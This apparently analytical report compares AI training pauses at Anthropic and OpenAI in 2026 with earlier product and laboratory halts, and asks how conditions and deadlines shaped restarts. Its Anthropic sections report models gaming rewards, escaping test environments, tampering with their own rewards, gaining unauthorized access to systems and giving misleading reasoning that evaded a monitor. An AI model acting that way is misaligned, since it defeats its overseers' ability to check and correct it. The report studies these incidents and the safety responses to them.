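In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in RL was gaming its rewards. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer," even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the RL environments and resumed from a copy saved before the model learned the habit. The mistake was easy to undo because Anthropic noticed it within days and had that earlier copy.

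By spring, the company was creating RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. These problems led to the month-long freeze in April. The freeze stopped changes to the environments, so training runs that used existing environments may have continued.

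This was the most orderly pause of the year because it had a defined task, the rebuild, and a separate test for each environment, which needed a new certificate after repair. Each environment also had an owner, so it was clear who had to repair it.

Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It is now making alarms harder to dismiss. To see what such faults can do, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own rewards. This result explains why Anthropic wanted a certificate for each environment, though it doesn't show how much damage one or two missed flawed environments would do among many sound ones.

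Alongside the freeze, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also temporarily left pre-training and RL, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The criteria aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were. But each team had a reason to finish, since its normal work was on hold until it did.

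### Anthropic's summer pauses

On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company stopped outside partners from running such tests on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training.

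Anthropic restarted its own tests after adding a monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, searching the records of recent tests, and moving high-risk tests to better-isolated systems. Outside partners could resume testing once Anthropic had safety practices in place for them. By August 31, both kinds of testing and most RL had resumed.

Some high-risk RL environments still needed manual review that day, and others were waiting for an updated monitor that Anthropic planned to deploy soon. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said since whether either group restarted. Any that are still waiting have been on hold for about four months.

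The tests restarted while Anthropic was still investigating why its models had behaved this way. In October, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, in which it judged the incidents more serious than it had in its July report. It had also found a fourth incident that it missed in its first search. It could not identify a single root cause for the faulty reasoning behind the worst incident.

The restart may still have been reasonable. A company can reasonably resume work before it understands a fault, as long as it can keep the fault contained. Anthropic checked its new blocking monitors against the incidents and found that they reliably caught the behavior. But a second type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning was misleading. The case for restarting therefore depended heavily on the blocking monitors.

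METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is conducting an independent investigation. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual consent, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR can interview employees and see records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic was still planning this review at the end of August, after the tests had resumed, so METR's findings could not affect the restart, though they can influence how Anthropic handles its next pause.

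### Anthropic's next model waits until January

Anthropic planned to begin pre-training its next model in November. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

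Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Of all the pauses in 2026, this comes closest to having a review deadline, because it has an approximate date, a condition, and a stated consequence if the company doesn't meet the condition. But the announcement doesn't specify a day in January, who will decide, or what would count as enough progress. If January ended with no announcement, outsiders wouldn't know whether Anthropic had decided to extend the delay or hadn't yet decided.

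Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

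Both could be right, because a six-week delay can take away much of a company's lead over a rival without much affecting when the most dangerous systems arrive. If so, the benefit of the delay depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the time. The 18,000 repairs are more relevant to that than the number of weeks, but the figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate trivial faults from serious ones.

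Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article gives no end date for either delay and no conditions for lifting it.

### The 14-day wait

Under a rule introduced in the same announcement, Anthropic will wait at least 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the rule as an experiment. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

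Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities." A government agency could increase it substantially. Amodei thinks AI that builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding is dangerous and may soon be possible. But a complete ban on using AI to help build AI would be hard to define, because companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as filtering data. A wait avoids having to decide exactly which kinds of help are too dangerous.

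The wait limits the pace of progress because it applies to each new generation. If every model needs help from the one before it, a 14-day wait allows at most 365/14, or about 26, generations a year, even if training took no time. Training now takes much longer than that. If each generation takes 120 days, the wait makes the cycle about 12% longer. If AI help later cut training to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle 47% longer, so the rule slows progress more as progress speeds up. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for the new one.

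| | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest use of a model finished on March 1 | March 15 | April 30 to May 30 |
| Most generations in a year, if training took no time | 26 | 6 to 4 |
| Lifland's estimated delay to full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Lifland's estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |

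The last two rows give medians from very uncertain forecasts. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A rule covering only models with significantly greater capabilities would have less effect, because a company could make several smaller improvements without triggering it. Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer than 90 days.

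Anthropic's wait is at most about a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei argued that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Investors didn't seem to mind the announcements. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but one day's trading is poor evidence of what investors would think of a 90-day wait.

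Like any minimum wait, the 14-day wait can end without a review, and a serious problem that takes 20 days to find would be discovered too late. The 14 days will still help if staff use them for tests, and the restriction on capability research seems to let staff use the model for safety work. But the announced rule doesn't require the model to pass any test before it is used.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which argues for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Unlike a waiting period, which always runs out, a capability limit could hold a model back for as long as the model exceeded it.

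### Conditions and dates compared

| Pause | Condition for restarting | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: code and tool use in research, July | Each job is safe under the new controls | None | Jobs restarted one by one |
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for deployment | None published before it ended | None | Restarted after two weeks |
| OpenAI: Astra work, August | Meets stricter security requirements | None | Safeguards judged sufficient for release after 25 days |
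| OpenAI: largest RL run | More evidence on safeguards and behavior | None | Restarted August 28 |
| OpenAI: September halt | Confidence in additional safeguards | None | Restarted by October 23; one run cancelled |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra release | None published | None | Newer model released in November |
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments, April | Repair and new certification | None | Ended after about a month |
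| Anthropic: reassigned teams | Exit criteria for each team | None | Most returned by early summer |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | New monitoring, isolation and rules for partners | None | Restarted by August 31 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | New monitor, or review by hand | None | Most restarted within weeks; the rest unclear |
| Anthropic: next pre-training run | Satisfactory safety and security progress | January | Still on hold |
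| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | None reported | None reported | Paused as of November 30 |

Most of the pauses had a condition but no date, and only the delayed pre-training run has both. The 14-day wait, which isn't in the table because it will apply to future models, has a fixed length and no condition. No pause with a published date has ended yet, so we can't tell from the 2026 cases whether a date helps.

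Pauses that had conditions but no deadline mostly ended quickly. This is some evidence against the fear that such pauses will go on forever, at least when they stop work that the company badly wants to finish. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to restart its largest run, and it did so within weeks. For such work, a deadline may be less useful for preventing delay than for making the company record its reasons.

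The type of condition also affected how soon work restarted. Engineers can tell when they have moved a job to a more secure system or repaired an RL environment, and most of the work that depended on such tasks restarted in a month or two. The pauses with no known end mostly cover leftover work, such as OpenAI's small experimental runs and the RL environments that Anthropic still had to review by hand. The teams responsible may have restarted this work long ago without announcing it. If they didn't, a deadline would be most useful here, because few people outside those teams have a reason to ask about it.

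### How far outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence about these pauses comes from the two companies, which chose which pauses to disclose and often disclosed them only after work had restarted. Anthropic described its April freeze at the end of August, and OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause after it was over. The table omits any pause that neither company has mentioned, and a long, embarrassing one could easily be missing for that reason.

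Outside reporting adds little independent information and can confuse the order of events. For example, 北京商报 presented the reassignment of about 150 Anthropic engineers as a response to the summer incidents, but Anthropic dates that effort to April, months before it discovered the incidents. Readers who relied on the newspaper would think the incidents led to a larger pause than they did.

Giving outside evaluators more access may improve this. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier developer. They could check whether a company met its own conditions before it restarted, which readers can't do from the company's blog posts. Amodei would also let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process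 meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports both ideas but still expects disputes over blocked models, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature to settle them.

Lifland's larger criticism is that these pauses are far too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate one. Amodei thinks a general stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

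In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the strategy behind Anthropic's measures. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices, and it has more influence over them when it leads the field. Mowshowitz argues that this strategy also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate." On this view, a company can review each pause carefully and still move much too fast overall.

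Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The 2026 resumption conditions cover only whether a particular job, model or environment can restart, so a company could meet all of them without deciding whether it should build the next model.

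## How long have pauses of AI products lasted, compared with what was announced?

Among five prominent halts of AI products already in use, the shortest lasted 18 days and the longest has lasted nearly six years and is still in effect. Amazon set a length for its halt and Google gave a rough estimate, but both halts lasted about six times as long as announced. Governments ordered the two shortest halts. But a state agency also stopped the robotaxi company Cruise in California, and its driverless cars never came back.

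Product pauses are easier to check than pauses in model development, because customers notice when a product disappears and returns. The lengths below count up to the day the company or authority announced the end of the pause.

| Halt | Began | Announced length | Actual length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: police use of face recognition | June 10, 2020 | One year | At least 71 months | Still in force in May 2026 |
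| Google: Gemini's images of people | February 22, 2024 | "Couple of weeks, few weeks" | 188 days | Returned, at first for paying users |
| Cruise: driverless cars | October 26, 2023 | None | 411 days | Cancelled |
| Italy: ChatGPT | March 31, 2023 | None | 28 days | Restored with changes |
| United States: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | "Until further notice" | 18 days | Restored with changes, Mythos 5 only for some users |

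### Amazon's one-year moratorium

Rekognition is an Amazon cloud service that analyzes images and can compare faces across them. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition for a year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules." Amazon did not say in the two-paragraph announcement what it would do if Congress passed nothing.

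Congress did not pass a law on police use of facial recognition. On May 18, 2021, about three weeks before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it until further notice. According to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021), the company did not comment on its reasons.

In 2020, Reuters reported that Microsoft would wait for federal regulation before selling face recognition to the police, with no end date for the pause. Amazon had set an end date and hoped for a new law. Once it dropped the date, it was in much the same position as Microsoft, except that it had never formally made a new law the condition for restarting.

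AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still included the moratorium in its service terms of May 11, 2026. The terms bar police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, but exempt searches for missing people. This is narrower than the original announcement, which referred to police use of the technology in general. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports, based on archived copies of the terms, that the limit to criminal investigations first appeared on June 26, 2020, 16 days after the announcement. Amazon may have intended that limit all along, but the announcement didn't mention it.

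It is also unclear which agencies count as police. In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found a Justice Department list of AI projects that included the FBI's use of Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium in a statement to Computer Weekly, and pointed out that Rekognition does many things besides comparing faces. The FBI declined to comment. The AWS terms ban police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but a few lines earlier they contain rules for "law enforcement agencies" that do so. The terms define law enforcement agencies but not police departments, which seems to leave room for a federal agency to do what a city police force can't.

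In Britain, a former employee has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling Rekognition to British police. Amazon denies it, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. If the allegation is true, Amazon has not fully observed the moratorium during its 71 months.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people. Users soon found that it sometimes gave historical figures the wrong race, and critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google stopped the feature about three weeks after launch.

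The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but had overlooked requests for which a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said Google planned to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, but he gave no date.

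Three days later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at a conference in Barcelona that he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks," according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The feature took 26 weeks to return, which is more than six times as long as he had hoped if "a few weeks" meant four.

On August 28, Google announced that Gemini would again generate people, using a new image model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English only, and Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. The company credited technical improvements and more thorough testing.

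Hassabis had only forecast a return within a few weeks, so nobody at Google had to decide anything when that time was up. The feature came back with a new model, which suggests that the repair had become part of the normal product schedule. That may have been sensible, since patching the old model could have embarrassed Google again. But people waiting for the feature had no revised date.

### Cruise

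Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, ran driverless taxis in several American cities. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The suspension had no set length. The department told Cruise what steps it had to take to apply for reinstatement, and would not approve an application until satisfied that Cruise had completed them.

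Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city too. It said it would use the time to examine its processes and earn back public trust, and gave no end date. In the spring of 2024, it sent cars back to Phoenix, first with people driving them and then with safety drivers supervising the software. This partial resumption let Cruise gather evidence without returning to driverless operation.

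Cruise had gotten no further than that when GM announced, on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. GM said expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year and planned to use Cruise's technology for driver assistance in ordinary cars.

GM's decision formally ended the pause after 411 days. GM made it for business reasons, and it didn't settle whether Cruise's cars had become safe enough to return, so a regulator reviewing another company's crash can't learn from the outcome what would have satisfied California.

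### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced on March 31, 2023 that OpenAI must immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The regulator objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also made false statements about real people. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems.

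On April 12, the Garante published a list of requirements, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, establish a legal basis for training on personal data, let people object to the use of their data, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. If it did so, the regulator would lift the block. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, two days before the deadline.

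April 30 was a deadline for OpenAI to comply, not for the regulator to review, because the published list of requirements set no time limit for the regulator's answer. If OpenAI had missed the date, the block would have continued. The deadline was effective partly because OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do.

The regulator also separated urgent requirements from the rest, as the US Energy Department's reviewers do before a nuclear facility restarts. OpenAI had until May 15 to begin a public information campaign, until May 31 to submit a plan for proper age verification, and until September 30 to carry out that plan. If the Garante had required all of this before lifting the block, ChatGPT could have been unavailable for six months.

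OpenAI told the Garante that it had no technical way to resolve one of the original complaints, because it couldn't correct false statements about people inside the model. It offered to let people request the deletion of inaccurate information instead. The Garante accepted this for the time being and continued its investigation until December 2024. If it had kept the block in place until ChatGPT stopped inventing facts about people, the block might never have ended.

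### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

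Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the requirement would apply "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter described how to apply for a license but included no review date or explanation of the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had so far provided only verbal evidence of a possible way around the model's safeguards.

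Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. A 2018 export-control law allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The export regulations allow the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries.

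Lawyers doubted that either power authorized the order. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule applies to listed countries such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

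In a letter dated June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the criteria for restoring access, the timeline, and who in the administration would decide, all of which were missing from the pause rule (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for answers by June 26. That day, Lutnick instead sent Anthropic a second letter that let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

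The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Based on the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the outage had lasted 18 days when the controls ended, though estimates in news reports ranged from two to three weeks. Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government.

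The repair targeted one technique, which researchers at Amazon had used to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Government researchers tested the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. In return for the US lifting its restrictions, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

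Whether the halt prevented any harm is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that no review by other departments was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

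This halt was the shortest of the five, but its ending is the least settled. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the department has set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this unpredictability is bad for investors and does not help security.

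### Why some halts ended quickly

The cases differ in several ways that could explain their length.

| Halt | Published conditions | Date | Who could end it | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | None, only a hope for legislation | One year, then none | Amazon | One group of customers |
| Gemini | Significant improvement and extensive testing | An informal estimate | Google | One feature |
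| Cruise | None in detail; the regulator gave Cruise a list of steps | None | Cruise, with the regulators' consent in California | Its driverless service |
| ChatGPT | A detailed list | April 30, for OpenAI to comply | The Italian regulator | One national market |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | None | The Commerce Department | Its two newest models, worldwide |

Amazon's halt was the only one with a fixed length from the start, and it has lasted longest, so a date alone clearly wasn't enough to keep a pause short. Amazon could extend the halt without penalty and didn't have to give a reason. The Italian date was useful to the people doing the work because it came with a list of tasks and a promise about what would follow.

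Published conditions probably helped in Italy, but the American halt ended sooner without them. Anthropic and the department negotiated the conditions in private, and technical staff from both sides met three days after the order. Private negotiation can be quick when one company is dealing with one department over one fault, but it gives other companies little guidance, and outsiders can't check whether the department asked for enough.

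An outside authority may speed up a restart because the company that wants its product back has to persuade someone else, as it does under an FDA clinical hold. Amazon and Google had only themselves to persuade. But Cruise had both a regulator and a list of steps, and its driverless service still didn't return, so an outside authority isn't enough to guarantee a restart.

Commercial pressure explains the length of four of the pauses fairly well. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks before it lost its newest models. OpenAI lost access to Italy and faced the risk that other European regulators would follow. Amazon could still sell Rekognition to everyone except the police, and Google still had a chatbot that could draw anything but people. Because Amazon's and Google's halts were narrow, they did less damage to customers, but they also gave few people inside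 either company a reason to hurry. The same thing may have happened to the leftover experiments and RL environments after the 2026 training pauses.

Cruise is the exception, because its halt cost a great deal. The expense was presumably a reason to get the cars back on the road at first, and later became a reason for GM to give up. An expensive pause puts commercial pressure on a company to end it, which the company can do by resuming the project or by cancelling it.

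The difficulty of the problem explains the order of the cases at least as well as anything else. Anthropic needed a filter against one known technique, and OpenAI needed notices, forms and an age question. Google had to change how a model represents people. Cruise had to show that its cars could cope with rare accidents and that regulators could trust its reports. Amazon was waiting for Congress. But difficulty depends partly on what the reviewer demands. Fable 5 might still be offline if the Commerce Department had required safeguards that are impossible to bypass, which Anthropic suspects no developer can currently build.

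Five cases are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. Even if the length of a halt were unrelated to who ordered it, the two national governments' halts would be the two shortest of the five one time in ten. With several explanations to choose from, it isn't surprising that one or two fit. The pattern also depends on how Cruise is classified, since California stopped Cruise's cars before the company did. If Cruise counts as a government halt, government halts range from 18 to 411 days.

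The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. A company that removes a feature for three days and restores it on schedule gets little coverage, so the list probably exaggerates how often companies overrun. It may also leave out obscure products that companies said they were pausing and never mentioned again. These figures are not enough to estimate the usual overrun, or to conclude that putting a government in charge would make an AI company's own pauses shorter.

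Nor do the lengths show whether the quick restarts were safe, any more than they did for OpenAI's training pauses.

### When a long halt is right

Amazon's moratorium has the worst overrun, but it may also be the easiest to defend. The company wanted Congress to write rules for police use of face recognition, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed any. If the lack of rules was a good reason to stop in 2020, it was still a good reason on June 10, 2021, and restarting then just because the year was over would have been a bad decision. Faulty matches can put innocent people in jail, and the American Civil Liberties Union told Reuters in 2021 that the technology had already led to the wrongful arrest of several Black men.

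The halt may also have led police to miss suspects whom the software would have found. The victims in those cases are as hard to identify as the patients who die waiting for a drug. Some campaigners wanted Amazon to make the ban permanent. People on either side could reasonably ask Amazon for a decision, which it has avoided making in public since 2021.

Making a pause depend on legislation is particularly risky, because Congress has no duty to act and Amazon can't pass the law itself. Such a pause needs a fallback. Amazon could have decided in advance to either make the ban permanent or write its own rules if, say, three years passed without a federal law. It has written some rules in the AWS terms, which require law enforcement agencies to have a trained person independently examine the evidence before acting on a match, and to disclose publicly that they use the technology. Amazon hasn't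 explained why these rules are good enough for those agencies but not for police departments.

Since the moratorium began, several states, including Maine, Virginia and Colorado, have passed their own laws on police use of face recognition, so Amazon could consider lifting the ban in states whose rules it thinks adequate. It could also test whether Rekognition still makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, a finding from outside researchers that the company disputed. Either review might well end with the ban still in place. Renewing the moratorium a year at a time would have required only five short statements from Amazon between 2021 and 2025, each giving the reason for another year.

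## Which halts at research laboratories dragged on, and why?

In 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause and kept it going for a year. A US funding pause on similar research lasted more than three years, and one process at the Los Alamos plutonium facility stayed shut for nearly twelve years. Some Japanese reactors that stopped after the 2011 Fukushima accident have yet to restart. Part of the delay was due to hazards that nobody had fixed. Much of the rest was spent waiting for somebody to write the rules, or for a few specialists to work through a long queue.

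### The flu researchers' 60 days

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

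On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause also covered experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets, according to the announcement, reprinted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Fouchier acknowledged that the organizers worried about government action to stop the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded Fouchier's and Kawaoka's studies, praised the researchers for allowing time to discuss the risks.

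The 60 days ran out on March 20, but the researchers didn't restart. They were waiting for governments to settle the safety rules, and no single body had authority over laboratories in so many countries.

By October, governments disagreed about how much containment H5N1 research needed. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, reported that a Dutch advisory commission still thought it appropriate for Fouchier's laboratory to use its existing precautions, an enhanced form of the second-highest level of containment. Canada's public health agency wanted the highest level for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. Neither country was obliged to persuade the other, so researchers who waited for them to agree might have waited indefinitely.

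In January 2013, the researchers themselves ended the pause on avian flu transmission studies. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, says the pause's aims had been met in some countries and were "close to being met in others." The pause had lasted 369 days, about six times its announced length, roughly the same overrun as Amazon's and Google's product halts.

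The extra ten months gave governments time to consider rules that they arguably should have had before the experiments began. But the people who wanted to restart also decided when conditions were good enough, and nobody else had to approve the restart, even if they were wrong about the danger.

### A funding pause that waited for a policy

The US government imposed its own pause on October 17, 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and bird flu. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of SARS and MERS, two coronavirus diseases that can kill people.

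The pause in funding for gain-of-function research was to last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy, according to an NIH statement quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation. This condition had no deadline, and three bodies worked on the policy in turn. An advisory board on biosecurity issued its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. The White House took almost eight more months to turn them into guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services took another 11 months to adopt its own framework, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19, 2017.

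None of these steps was absurdly slow for a government deciding a hard question. But each body could take its time without being responsible for the 38-month total, and the research teams had nobody to ask for a decision by a particular date.

The pause initially halted 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. A funding agency could exempt work it considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH released about half of the projects this way, including some to develop the MERS-susceptible mice that researchers needed to test vaccines and treatments. MERS reached South Korea in 2015 and infected more than 180 people there, so making those teams wait for the new policy could have been harmful.

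The other projects lost up to three years of work on how dangerous viruses change. No pandemic started in a laboratory whose experiment the pause had stopped, but nobody can know whether the pause prevented one.

The policy was a modest result for a three-year pause. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the framework but still saw open questions, such as how to publish the results responsibly. The panel created by the policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). Perhaps few experiments were dangerous, but the funding agencies also decided which ones the panel would see, so it may have missed some that it should have reviewed.

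### The 2025 order and its 120 days

The next pause did have a deadline. On May 5, 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* ordered the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research." It gave the director of the White House science office 120 days, until September 2, to produce a new oversight policy. The suspension would last at least until that policy was complete. Agencies had to report any exceptions to the science office for review.

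A different policy, written in 2024, had been due to take effect on May 6, one day after the order. Research institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The White House released the replacement policy on July 28, 2026, 329 days late. The weakness was probably that the suspension continued automatically while the policy was late, which hurt the researchers but had little effect on the office that missed the deadline. The lack of a named official or a date can't explain the delay, because this time there were both.

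The new rules end the pause for some projects by cancelling them. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that nobody should do research whose potential benefits clearly don't outweigh its risks. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and are meant, or substantially likely, to produce any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a second category, "potential" dangerous research. Scientists can still propose this work, but they and their institution must first weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. A new independent board will serve all the funding agencies, which should make it harder for an agency to keep a doubtful project from reviewers.

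The ban mostly excludes purely computational work unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern," according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). An interagency group will monitor how AI is changing biology.

The release didn't immediately restart the flagged projects. The government gave itself 90 days, until October 26, to set up the board and 120 days, until November 25, to publish detailed guidance. In August, Cobb wrote that research flagged under a June 2025 NIH notice would remain suspended until the agencies finished their guidance and review arrangements. If the agencies are late, the suspension continues, as it did after the first missed deadline.

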